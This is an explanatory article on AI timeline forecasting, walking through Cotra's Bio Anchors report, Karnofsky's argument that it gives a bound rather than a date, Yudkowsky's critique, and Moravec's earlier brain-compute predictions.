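She roughly checked the formula by considering a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person, with a horizon of one hour. She guessed that it would need to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, which would have cost $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. But nobody would have done it either if no amount of money could produce such a model, so this check could not have shown that the formula was too optimistic.

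### Lifetime, genome and evolution

An intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied the 10^24 FLOP by 1,000 to get the median for her lifetime anchor. Her reasons were that GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, that babies may start out with expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a network would have to learn, and that, in Christiano's comparison, technologies cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

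She was still sceptical because, even after multiplying by 1,000, the estimate implied a substantial chance that a run no bigger than AlphaStar's, which cost about $1 million, would have been enough. Companies could easily have afforded this and more for a transformative model, but none had one. She therefore set the probability of needing less than 10^23 FLOP to zero for every anchor. She also reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others. The lifetime anchor's median rose from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

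Cotra based the genome anchor on the idea that evolution searched through small genomes that code for large brains, rather than through the brains themselves. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. If researchers could describe a brain-sized network with that many parameters, they would need far fewer training examples, and the median estimate of training compute would be about 3 × 10^33 FLOP even with a horizon of several years. She doubted that anyone could soon design such a network. It would do millions of operations per parameter, compared with one to a hundred in ordinary networks, and researchers would surely be building such networks already if it were easy. On this theory, a model that learns video games would cost less than $3 million to train, but various attempts had failed to produce one. She gave the genome anchor a 10% weight, mainly because the size of the genome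 might indicate how much of the training needs long examples.

For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 of these animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

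Cotra expected researchers to need less computation than evolution used. Animal populations depend on how many animals the environment can support, so they were probably much larger than a search for intelligence needed, and luck partly determines which animals survive in the wild. But she left the median at 10^41, partly to make up for computation she hadn't counted, such as any done by cells before neurons evolved.

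She thought there was a 10% chance that transformative AI would need even more computation than this, so that none of her anchors would be enough. She could understand somebody saying 25%, but couldn't see how to defend 50%. Machines could already recognise objects and control movement after vastly less computation than it took to evolve those abilities, and AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than a second of evolution. She assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, nobody would build transformative AI this century.

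Cotra chose the other probabilities by starting with the largest amount of compute. She was 90% confident that the amount in the evolution anchor or less would be enough, and 80% confident that the amount in the long-horizon anchor or less would be. She then divided the 80% among the anchors other than evolution according to how plausible each seemed, which she said depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

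| Anchor | What it assumes | Median 2020 requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times a brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter for each byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
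| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Some summaries of Bio Anchors give different figures. Alexander's first Astral Codex Ten review gives 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 for the three horizons, and his 2026 post on the same blog mentions five anchors and puts evolution at 10^45.

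### Prices, budgets and better algorithms

A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor implied a training run costing $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP by 2025 and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years after that. Her forecast was faster than the recent pace because she had heard good things about some upcoming chips. She considered her price forecasts for after 2040 fairly unreliable.

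Spending on the largest training runs had been rising very quickly. Cotra extended that trend to reach $1 billion for a single run in 2025. She then assumed that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the leading economy, which would grow by 3% a year. Alexander compared the 1% share with the Manhattan Project, which at its height took about 0.5% of American GDP, or about $100 billion a year at today's scale.

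For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained several image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each when it matched AlexNet, the best-known network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They also reported that the running time of commercial software on a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years on unchanged hardware. Christiano thought an older survey by Katja Grace, covering six areas of computing, showed halving times of 13 to 36 months.

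Cotra assumed a slower rate than the sixteen months measured on the image task, with the compute requirement halving roughly every two to three years. She did so because large groups of researchers could work on the image task itself and measure every gain, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress on that would have to come indirectly, from better methods for other tasks. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. Over twenty years, a halving every sixteen months reduces the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold for a halving every two years and about 100-fold for one every three years.

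In a passage that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten, Cotra admitted that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main input. She expected many readers to want a different number. Alexander later blamed this estimate for most of the forecast's error.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for training every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total improvement at factors ranging from 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

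### From FLOP to a year

The table combines the inputs for the medium-horizon anchor, whose median requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until it is 1,000 times lower. It uses American GDP, about $21 trillion in 2020, for the leading economy. It assumes that the limits on spending and algorithmic progress take effect suddenly, which is simpler than Cotra's spending curve.

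| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP somebody could buy | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2045 | 10^20 | $440 billion | 5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

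The amount of compute somebody could buy overtakes the amount needed for AGI in about 2044. In 2025 the amount needed was seven orders of magnitude larger, and cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms together shrink that gap by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

By the same arithmetic, the median requirement becomes affordable in about 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short horizon, 2043 for the genome, 2063 for the long horizon and 2078 for evolution. Although the requirements differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, the dates are only fifty years apart. Alexander found it suspicious that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 when most of the inputs were rough guesses. This happens largely because affordable computation grows so quickly before the early 2040s that it passes several very different requirements in a short time. After that, spending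 can grow only as fast as the economy, so each further order of magnitude takes more than seven years.

The limit on algorithmic progress also matters, because the date changes little unless both the limit and the rate of progress change. For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms reach their 1,000-fold limit in 2040, four years before anybody can afford the training run. Replacing Cotra's two-year halving time for compute requirements with Hernandez and Brown's sixteen months would therefore leave the date at 2044. Removing the limit as well would move it to 2039.

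### The distribution

Each anchor is a wide probability distribution over the FLOP needed, and Cotra averaged the six full distributions, rather than just their medians, using her weights. For any given year, this gave her the probability that somebody could afford the FLOP needed at that point. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review, the result was a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

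The overall median is later than 2044 mainly because of the other anchors. By 2044, the long-horizon and evolution anchors add very little probability, and the 10% assigned to "none of these" never adds any. That 10% also limits the total to 90%, even if every anchor's requirement became affordable.

Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions as reasonable alternatives to her best guess. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess, and 45% in the aggressive version. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, recommended using the results to judge which dates would be surprising, not to pick a likely year.

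Alexander gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor none, cut the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth to 2%. He also assumed that better algorithms halve the compute required every 18 months and that the price of compute halves every three and a half years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He concluded that the changes didn't do much, but several of them offset each other. More weight on the lifetime anchor and faster algorithmic progress bring the date forward, while smaller budgets and slower chip progress push it back. Changing all the inputs in the same direction would have moved the median much further.

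### How this differs from Moravec's calculation

Cotra's figure for running a human-level model, 10^16 FLOP/s, is 1,000 times Moravec's figure for the brain. That difference alone wouldn't have delayed her forecast, because the Fugaku supercomputer was already fast enough in 2020. Nearly all of the wait in her forecast comes from training. Even at Fugaku's full speed, the medium-horizon training run would have taken more than two billion years.

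She also measured supply differently from Moravec, who followed the speed of the machines. She asked how much computation a company or government would be willing to buy for a single project, so her forecast depends on a guess about future spending that his didn't need. If she had assumed that spending would stay at $1 billion, her date for when the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable would have been about 2066 instead of 2044.

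Moravec gave one estimate of the compute required and one date, so the absence of human-level AI in 2010 was enough to show that he was wrong. Cotra's forecast is harder to refute because she spread her probability over seventeen orders of magnitude or more. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, for example, so its arrival that year would not have shown that she was wrong.

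### Would the method have given 2050 in earlier years?

In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character "OpenPhil" protests that the Bio Anchors report tries to show that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. If so, the method has no built-in tendency to put AGI thirty years away, because someone using it in 1990 would have said sixty years. Yudkowsky wrote this line himself, and his character Eliezer interrupts before "OpenPhil" can give any evidence.

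If computing power grows tenfold every five years, a forecaster who starts ten years earlier has computers 100 times weaker and must wait exactly ten years longer for them to become powerful enough. The forecast date is therefore the same from any starting year, provided that the trends are steady and the estimate of the computing power required doesn't change. Running Cotra's 2020 inputs from an earlier year would automatically give about 2050, whether or not 2050 was a good forecast.

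It is much less clear what somebody would have forecast in, say, 2000 using only what people knew then. The figures for the lifetime, the genome and evolution might have been similar, since they depend on biology. But the three brain-sized-network anchors, which hold 65% of the probability, rely on scaling laws and network designs from the 2010s. The rapid growth in spending on training runs is also recent, and a forecaster who left it out would have got a later date. A forecaster used to the price of computation halving every eighteen months, however, would probably have extended that faster trend and got an earlier date. These errors might by luck have cancelled out and left the forecast near 2050.

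## The reply that Bio Anchors gives a bound, not a date

Yudkowsky treated 2050 as Cotra's guess at the date of AGI. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky mainly answered that she had estimated when one particular way of building AGI would become affordable, which gives a rough upper bound on how long AGI is likely to take. He relied on what Cotra had written about AGI arriving by some other route.

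In the route she called the big model path, somebody trains one very large network, using methods like those of 2020, and pays for however much computation that takes. She thought the year in which this became affordable was informative even if nobody ever did it, because by then somebody would plausibly have built transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". Finding a cheaper route would only make the date earlier.

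### The argument as an inequality

Let T be the year AGI arrives and y some future year. The big model path delivers AGI by year y if somebody can afford the computation by then, the method works with that much computation, the other things a training run needs are ready, and somebody pays. If all of this happens, AGI has arrived by year y, perhaps earlier and by a cheaper route. So

P(T ≤ y) ≥ P(affordable) × P(works) × P(ready) × P(paid for),

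where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2055. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that the method will work, an 80% chance that the data and other inputs will be ready, and a 90% chance that somebody will pay for it. Multiplying these gives 30%, so she should put the chance of AGI by 2055 at 30% or more.

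The rest of her probability has to come from other routes. If p is the 30% and q is the chance that AGI arrives some other way when the big model path doesn't deliver it, then

P(T ≤ y) = p + (1 − p) × q.

With q at 30%, the total is 51%. The table keeps her other numbers and varies q and the chance that the method works.

| Chance that the method works | Other routes: 10% | Other routes: 30% | Other routes: 60% |
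|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 51% | 72% |
| 40% | 26% | 42% | 67% |
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 62% |

A forecaster who gives other routes a 60% chance has little reason to care whether the big model path works, since her total only moves between 62% and 72%. If she gives them 10%, her total depends mostly on that path. Karnofsky wanted Bio Anchors mainly for people in this second position. He described it as a tool for moving away from what he took to be most people's intuition, "This is nowhere close to happening, ignore it".

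Cotra's published probabilities cover most but not all of the product in the inequality. She wrote that her model was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". It estimated the chance that some project could obtain enough computation to train a transformative model with contemporary methods. Her spending forecast covers whether somebody pays, and the 10% she set aside for "none of these" allows for the method failing at every scale she considered. She also didn't intend each anchor as a recipe. She assumed that at any level of difficulty, besides the method she described, there were many ways to build transformative AI that nobody had thought of yet.

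### Data and other things a training run needs

Karnofsky acknowledged that Cotra's numbers mostly leave out whether everything besides computation is ready. A developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest, find a way to give the AI an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. He allowed that this last step might be prohibitively difficult. He also thought it very unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI in a single giant training run. He expected narrow systems to earn money first, which would bring in funding, attention and data from users, until some combination of broader systems could automate enough of science. He defended the bound by arguing that if computation became plentiful and something else held AI back, companies would have strong incentives and several decades to fix it.

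A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* thought the report passed too quickly over the question of what data or environments would teach an AI to do transformative work. In the commenter's view, developers had been lucky with GPT-3, which learned by predicting the next word, because people had already written a vast amount of text. If that approach stopped working, there might be no obvious way to use more computation. The commenter thought nobody knew what data or environments would be needed, and the only upper limit they could suggest was something like "the complete history of earth since life emerged".

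Another commenter replied that money can generally buy data. A company spending $10 billion on computation could spend a tenth as much to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build training environments. People also learn from very little data, so an AI that learned the way humans do might not need much either. The first commenter answered that we mostly see tasks with easily made data because people chose to work on those. Labelling videos is straightforward, but it isn't obvious what 2,000 professionals would write down to teach a machine to run a research programme.

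Neither commenter could put a number on this, but the inequality shows where it enters. Five years may not be enough to solve a hard data problem, but forty might be, so P(ready) should rise with the date, and the bound is much more convincing for 2070 than for 2030.

### Evolution as the most cautious bound

The evolution anchor is the one people most naturally treat as an upper limit. They reason that engineers surely won't need more computation than evolution used to produce human intelligence. Yudkowsky had dismissed a figure of 10^43 operations from someone on the internet, but Karnofsky suspected that even this person was really arguing for a soft upper bound. Karnofsky found it reasonable to reject 10^43 as a median, but hard to see how it could be irrelevant.

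Karnofsky guessed only that people will need no more computation than evolution took. That can hold even if, as Adam Shimi objects, evolution and human researchers search in different ways.

The two positions are compatible, because Shimi was attacking the idea that the two amounts of compute should be about equal, and Karnofsky was defending the idea that one is no larger than the other. Suppose a hiker without a map wandered for ten days before reaching a summit. A second hiker who has a map will probably take a different route. It would be silly to predict that she will also take ten days, but sensible to bet that she will take no longer. If the map is wrong, she can still follow the first hiker's tracks, provided she can find them.

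The weak part of the evolution anchor is the condition that engineers know how to repeat evolution. *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report* argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of network designs that contains one capable of AGI and is also small or orderly enough to search efficiently. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by animals' brains, although a re-run of evolution would also have to simulate their environment. Cotra thought the brains would probably account for most of the computation, but she wasn't sure.

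If simulating the environment took 1,000 times as much computation as the brains, the median for this anchor would rise from 10^41 FLOP to 10^44. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, each extra order of magnitude takes more than seven years, so the median would become affordable more than twenty years later.

Shimi accepted that a complete simulation of evolution would set an upper limit on the compute needed for AGI. But he thought this limit was too high and too uncertain to have any bearing on dates. The uncertainty arises because nobody knows how much detail the simulation would need. Karnofsky answered that the evolution anchor still implied roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. He added that this anchor played a minor part in the report, which gives most of its weight to networks the size of a brain.

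### A bound and a central estimate at once

Cotra decided to interpret her probabilities as "a rough central estimate", neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive. The bounding argument alone would make them minimums, so the true chance of transformative AI by any date would be at least as high as the one she gave. She considered reading them this way. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her numbers were too low, partly because they thought the anchors that required less compute were more likely than she did.

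Cotra expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI for a year as early as 2025, because a few years is too short a time to build datasets, test systems for robustness and satisfy regulators. But she expected it to underestimate the chance for a year as late as 2075, because by then somebody would probably have found an entirely different path.

The equation above shows how a number can be both a bound and a central estimate. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance for some year, and there is an 80% chance that the other inputs will be ready. The big model path then contributes 40%. Other routes bring the total back to 50% if they have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding when the big model path fails. The model's probabilities are too high in earlier years, when the missing inputs matter more, and too low in later years, when the other routes matter more, so the two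 errors cancel somewhere in between.

So the two readings are compatible only if the errors happen to cancel near the middle of the distribution. Cotra didn't calculate whether they do. She said that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a better analysis would handle one at a time. According to Karnofsky, Cotra thought her median was structurally too late, for some of the same reasons as Yudkowsky, but she also adjusted in the other direction, partly because she felt that people who predict something so extraordinary carry a burden of proof.

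Karnofsky himself hadn't always emphasized bounds. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his earlier summary of the method, described it as the best available "best guess estimate", though less trustworthy than a model of how COVID-19 spreads. It was not as simple as such models, and it didn't have the decades of work by many experts behind climate models. His later piece on bounding contrasted Bio Anchors with climate models. Climate scientists try to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out influences that anybody can name and that will almost certainly matter.

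He then gave his own probabilities, along with the lowest and highest figures he could sympathise with.

| By | His probability | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% | 18% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | 50% by 2052 |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% | almost 80% |

He argued that by 2060 people would be "swimming in compute" and would have had forty years to sort out everything else, about as long as it had been since the Apple IIe came out. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a 60% to 65% probability, but here he lowered it to 50% because of the burden of proof.

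His probability for 2100 is lower than Cotra's, so he can't have been treating hers as minimums. He used "bound" more loosely, to mean that Bio Anchors makes some opinions hard to defend. That is a reasonable way to use an uncertain calculation, but it doesn't follow from the inequality, which limits only how late AGI is likely to be. He had separate reasons for his upper figure of 50% for 2036. Every case he had heard for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right, and he saw no particular reason to expect an entirely new method within fifteen years.

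Whether Cotra's 2052 is read as a central estimate or an upper limit also affects how to score it. If AGI arrives in 2030, 2052 will have been a poor central estimate but a correct upper limit. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that a date centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", which counts against 2052 only as a central estimate. Still, even a correct limit is not much help to somebody deciding what to do this year if AGI arrives decades before it.

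### If the big model path doesn't work

Yudkowsky briefly answered the bounding argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The bound holds only if the design can produce human intelligence. He called that assumption "not only tentative but probably false" because he expected GPT-style models to level off at about GPT-4, a level that later models have far surpassed. He added that the first AGI could have important parts that weren't neural networks, so the quantities Cotra estimated, such as the numbers of parameters and training examples, might not apply to it.

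Karnofsky replied that a slightly modified version of the claim seemed to him "tentative and probably true". He didn't expect the exact GPT design to produce transformative AI, but he thought something not far from it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed about P(works), and Karnofsky observed that Yudkowsky had spent little of his long post on it.

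Yudkowsky's rejection of the bound conflicts with a claim he makes later in his own dialogue, that Cotra's dates are too late. The character "OpenPhil" points out that he seems to have to choose between the two. If the big model path, or something like it, would work with roughly the computation Cotra estimated, her forecast is a soft upper bound, and he can add that better ideas will probably bring AGI sooner. If nobody knows whether it would work, or AGI might need far more computation than biology suggests, her forecast isn't a bound, but then he can't say it is predictably too late, since it could just as well be too early.

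This is why Yudkowsky split his criticism into two claims, that the biological estimate gives hardly any information about the date of AGI and that, judging by his own view of AI, Open Philanthropy's dates are too late. The claims are consistent because other evidence can show that an uninformative estimate is too late. But the fact that the estimate is uninformative is not itself evidence that AGI will come sooner. In the terms used above, Yudkowsky thought that P(works) was low and that other routes had a good chance of succeeding early, and he needed evidence for each.

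Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, sided with "OpenPhil" in the comments. He resolved the dilemma the other way, by accepting the bound. He thought that the amount of computation in Cotra's long-horizon anchor, and probably even in her medium-horizon one, would be enough, so her distribution was too late. It was therefore possible to accept her framework and its premises and still expect AGI much sooner than 2050.

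### Two anchors instead of one

Yudkowsky pictured the computation required for AGI falling from evolution's total towards that of a single brain, and he hoped this picture would at least lead "OpenPhil" to a slightly better answer. He imagined somebody in 1960 who owned a computer of unlimited power but knew almost nothing about how minds work. The way for that person to get AGI with the least computation might have been to run an enormous evolutionary contest between programs, which would take about 10^43 operations. Gradient descent had since cut that requirement by ten orders of magnitude.

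Ten orders of magnitude below 10^43 is 10^33 FLOP, not far from the 3 × 10^34 that Cotra gave as the median for her medium-horizon anchor. The lower end of the scale is the compute needed to run a brain, which is measured per second, while the rest of the scale is in total operations. Counting the brain's operations over 32 years, at Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, puts the lower end at about 10^24 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude below 10^33.

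Kokotajlo answered that this was "exactly what the bio anchors framework is already doing". Cotra had put the lifetime anchor at one end and the evolution anchor at the other, with almost all of her probability between them, and she had the compute requirement fall over time as people found better methods. But he agreed that her rate of decline was too slow. He thought it matched ordinary progress, and that about once a decade a really important idea, or a build-up of smaller ones, made progress faster. He doubted that AI in 2040 would look anything like the enormous training runs in her longer anchors.

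Yudkowsky's numbers don't support Kokotajlo's complaint about the rate. If the requirement fell by ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2020, it halved every 1.8 years on average, which is close to the two years Cotra assumed for her larger anchors. Bio Anchors differs from Yudkowsky's picture in how far the requirement can fall. Cotra limited the total improvement for the medium-horizon anchor to a factor of 1,000, so its median can never go below 3 × 10^31 FLOP. In Yudkowsky's picture, the requirement can keep falling towards the compute one brain uses, or below it.

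Yudkowsky also didn't think anyone should use the average. A single change of method had produced most of the drop, and some researchers might already know about the next one. He suspected that nobody could predict the timing until about two years before the event, and perhaps not even then. He wanted people to adopt plans that would work with that little warning, or less. Kokotajlo agreed but thought this changed the subject, because people have to make decisions now, such as whether to go to graduate school, and those decisions depend on some distribution over dates whether they write it down or not. He had also stopped relying on the six anchors and instead entered his own distribution over the computation needed, informed by the anchors and other evidence.

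Shimi thought Kokotajlo was still missing the point. He argued that anybody who can say how to turn computation into AGI knows how to build AGI, and so is already very close to building it. This holds only for cheap methods. A person could know a method that needed 10^41 FLOP and still have to wait half a century or more before anybody could afford it, and the bounding argument relies on such methods.

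### "What if you're wrong?"

The character Humbali gives a mathematical argument that Eliezer's chance of being wrong should move his dates towards 2050. Eliezer expects AGI earlier than Open Philanthropy does, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years. His distribution therefore has lower entropy, meaning it is less spread out. Humbali says that to the extent Eliezer might be mistaken, he should move towards the distribution with the highest entropy, and that this will make his median later.

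Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecaster with a median of 50,000 years. That forecaster's distribution is far more spread out than Humbali's, yet it seems overconfident even to Humbali. Humbali then retreats to claiming that a median of thirty years, with the probability spread over the next century, is about as uncertain as anybody can realistically be. He says that anyone who disagrees is bringing in extra assumptions, while his own are merely "natural and obvious".

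One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* pointed out that more entropy doesn't have to mean later dates, even without such extreme cases. Spreading some of the probability from the peak around 2050 over earlier years raises the entropy and moves the forecast earlier. The two forecasts below are invented, and they leave out everything after 2070 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Decade | Forecast with a peak | Flatter forecast |
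|---|---|---|
| 2021–2030 | 5% | 25% |
| 2031–2040 | 15% | 25% |
| 2041–2050 | 35% | 20% |
| 2051–2060 | 30% | 15% |
| 2061–2070 | 15% | 15% |
| Entropy | 2.09 bits | 2.29 bits |
| Median | about 2049 | end of 2040 |

The flatter forecast has higher entropy, and its median is about nine years earlier. Someone who believed the other forecast and followed Humbali's advice to move towards higher entropy could easily end up expecting AGI sooner.

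Other commenters asked how doubt should change a forecast. One said that a probability distribution already expresses a person's uncertainty, so reminding them that they might be wrong gives them no new information. Someone who finds a mistake in their reasoning should return to what they believed before they made it, and that earlier belief may not have been spread out or centred on 2050. Another commenter added that people can often say something about what a possibility they have overlooked would be like. Someone who has probably missed some ways of building AGI has, if anything, a reason to expect it sooner.

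Humbali's one remaining respectable argument is that Open Philanthropy's researchers are competent people who reached a different answer. Suppose somebody gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 on their own view, and would give it 30% if they accepted Cotra's. If they give their own view nine-tenths of the weight, they should settle on 66%. The size of the shift depends on how much they trust Cotra's reasoning. The character Eliezer refuses to move even that far. He says he does shift his dates later, because events have tended to come more slowly than he expects, but not towards 2050 in particular, and that reading Cotra's report made no difference to him. When Humbali appeals to what other people think, Eliezer asks why he should count Humbali's friends and not everybody on Earth.

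Open Philanthropy hadn't asked for what Humbali wanted. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that Bio Anchors gives no positive argument for changing their minds to people who expect AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. He doubted early dates mostly because he hadn't seen strong arguments for them and thought the people predicting them had a burden of proof. But he thought the report was useful against some biological arguments for early dates. For that reason it had made his own expected date later, and he guessed that it had made other people's earlier.

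A commenter replied that the burden of proof reverses when people have to decide what to do, because preparing too early usually does little harm, while people who assume that AGI is more than a generation away will find it easy to put off preparing. Karnofsky agreed. His median was about forty years away, but he said he often acted as though only ten to fifteen years were left, because he thought people's actions would matter most if the time was that short.

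## What Moravec and later forecasters predicted, and how well

Yudkowsky's case against brain-compute forecasts is partly historical. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", reviews earlier attempts, beginning with Moravec, who Yudkowsky says expected strong AI in about 2010. Most of the original forecasts survive, and they don't all match Yudkowsky's account. Moravec's date, the most important one, seems to have been 2028.

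### From the retina to the brain

Moravec spent the 1970s trying to make a computer steer a vehicle using a television camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), he complained that his program needed several minutes for each picture. He thought the standard computer for AI research was a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks like seeing.

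He redid the comparison more carefully for his 1988 book, and later set out the steps in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). The retina processes about ten images a second. For each image it sends the brain about a million signals, every one reporting an edge or a movement in some patch of the scene. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer doing the retina's job needs

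10^6 signals × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions per second.

He then scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. For the book he scaled by the number of neurons and arrived at 10^13 instructions per second, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). That made the brain equivalent to ten thousand retinas or, as he put it in *The Universal Robot*, ten thousand of the Cray 2 supercomputers of the day. By 1998 he preferred to scale by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The brain's volume is about 100,000 times the retina's, which raised his estimate to 10^14 instructions per second.

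The journal published readers' objections alongside his answers in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). One commentator, Anders Sandberg, didn't think the volumes of the brain and retina were comparable, since their structures are so different. He counted 10^11 to 10^12 neurons in the brain, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as in the retina. This would put the brain at 10^12 to 10^13, below Moravec's estimate, although Sandberg wrote, apparently by mistake, that Moravec's estimate was too small. He also counted the signals that pass between small groups of cells in the cortex and got 10^16. Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so computation should scale with volume. He didn't think counting signals was much use, because many signals may produce little useful computation.

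Moravec thought computer chess supported his figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs need about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, but nobody had measured its efficiency. If he had started from Sandberg's figure of 10^16, the efficiency would have had to be about one in 3,000, which sounds no less plausible for an activity that brains didn't evolve to do.

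### What the 1988 book predicted

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec expects a supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010 and concludes that strong AI will arrive around the same time. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that Moravec "just about nailed" the hardware forecast and that the actual year was 2008.

Moravec's hardware forecast did better than that, or at least erred in the other direction. In a sentence from the book that Christiano quoted in the comments, Moravec predicted that $10 million supercomputers would reach 10^13 instructions per second before 2010 and that $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. According to Moravec, several supercomputers had already passed 10^13 by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it by connecting 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million. Supercomputers reached 10^15, a hundred times higher, in 2008. The $1,000 milestone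 also came early, if a FLOP counts as one instruction. At the price of the V100 graphics chip, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOPs per second by 2020.

The two dates are twenty years apart because one machine costs ten thousand times as much as the other, and Moravec expected computation to get ten times cheaper every five years. His date for AI therefore depends on which machine he expected people to use.

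Christiano called Yudkowsky's reading uncharitable. He thought the surrounding text showed that Moravec expected AI to transform the world some time between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Another commenter cited page 68 of *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), where Moravec writes "Human equivalence in 40 years" about intelligent machines, not just their hardware, which puts the date at 2028. Someone else skimmed the book and found a passage predicting that the robots working beside people in half a century will reason far better than humans but perceive and move about as well. The publisher's summary also gives forty years for human equivalence.

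The writer Gwern Branwen reads Moravec's 1998 paper as forecasting only when cheap hardware would arrive, in the 2020s, and not how long it would then take to build powerful systems. He argues that there would be a delay because serious research could begin only once researchers had the hardware, just as deep learning took off only some time after computation became cheap enough for it. The paper supports this reading. Moravec expected home computers to match the brain before 2030, but thought machines would need until about the middle of the century to match people at the hardest skills, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

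Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, as his earlier date came to look less likely. Moravec did revise some of it, but the passage on page 68 dates from 1988.

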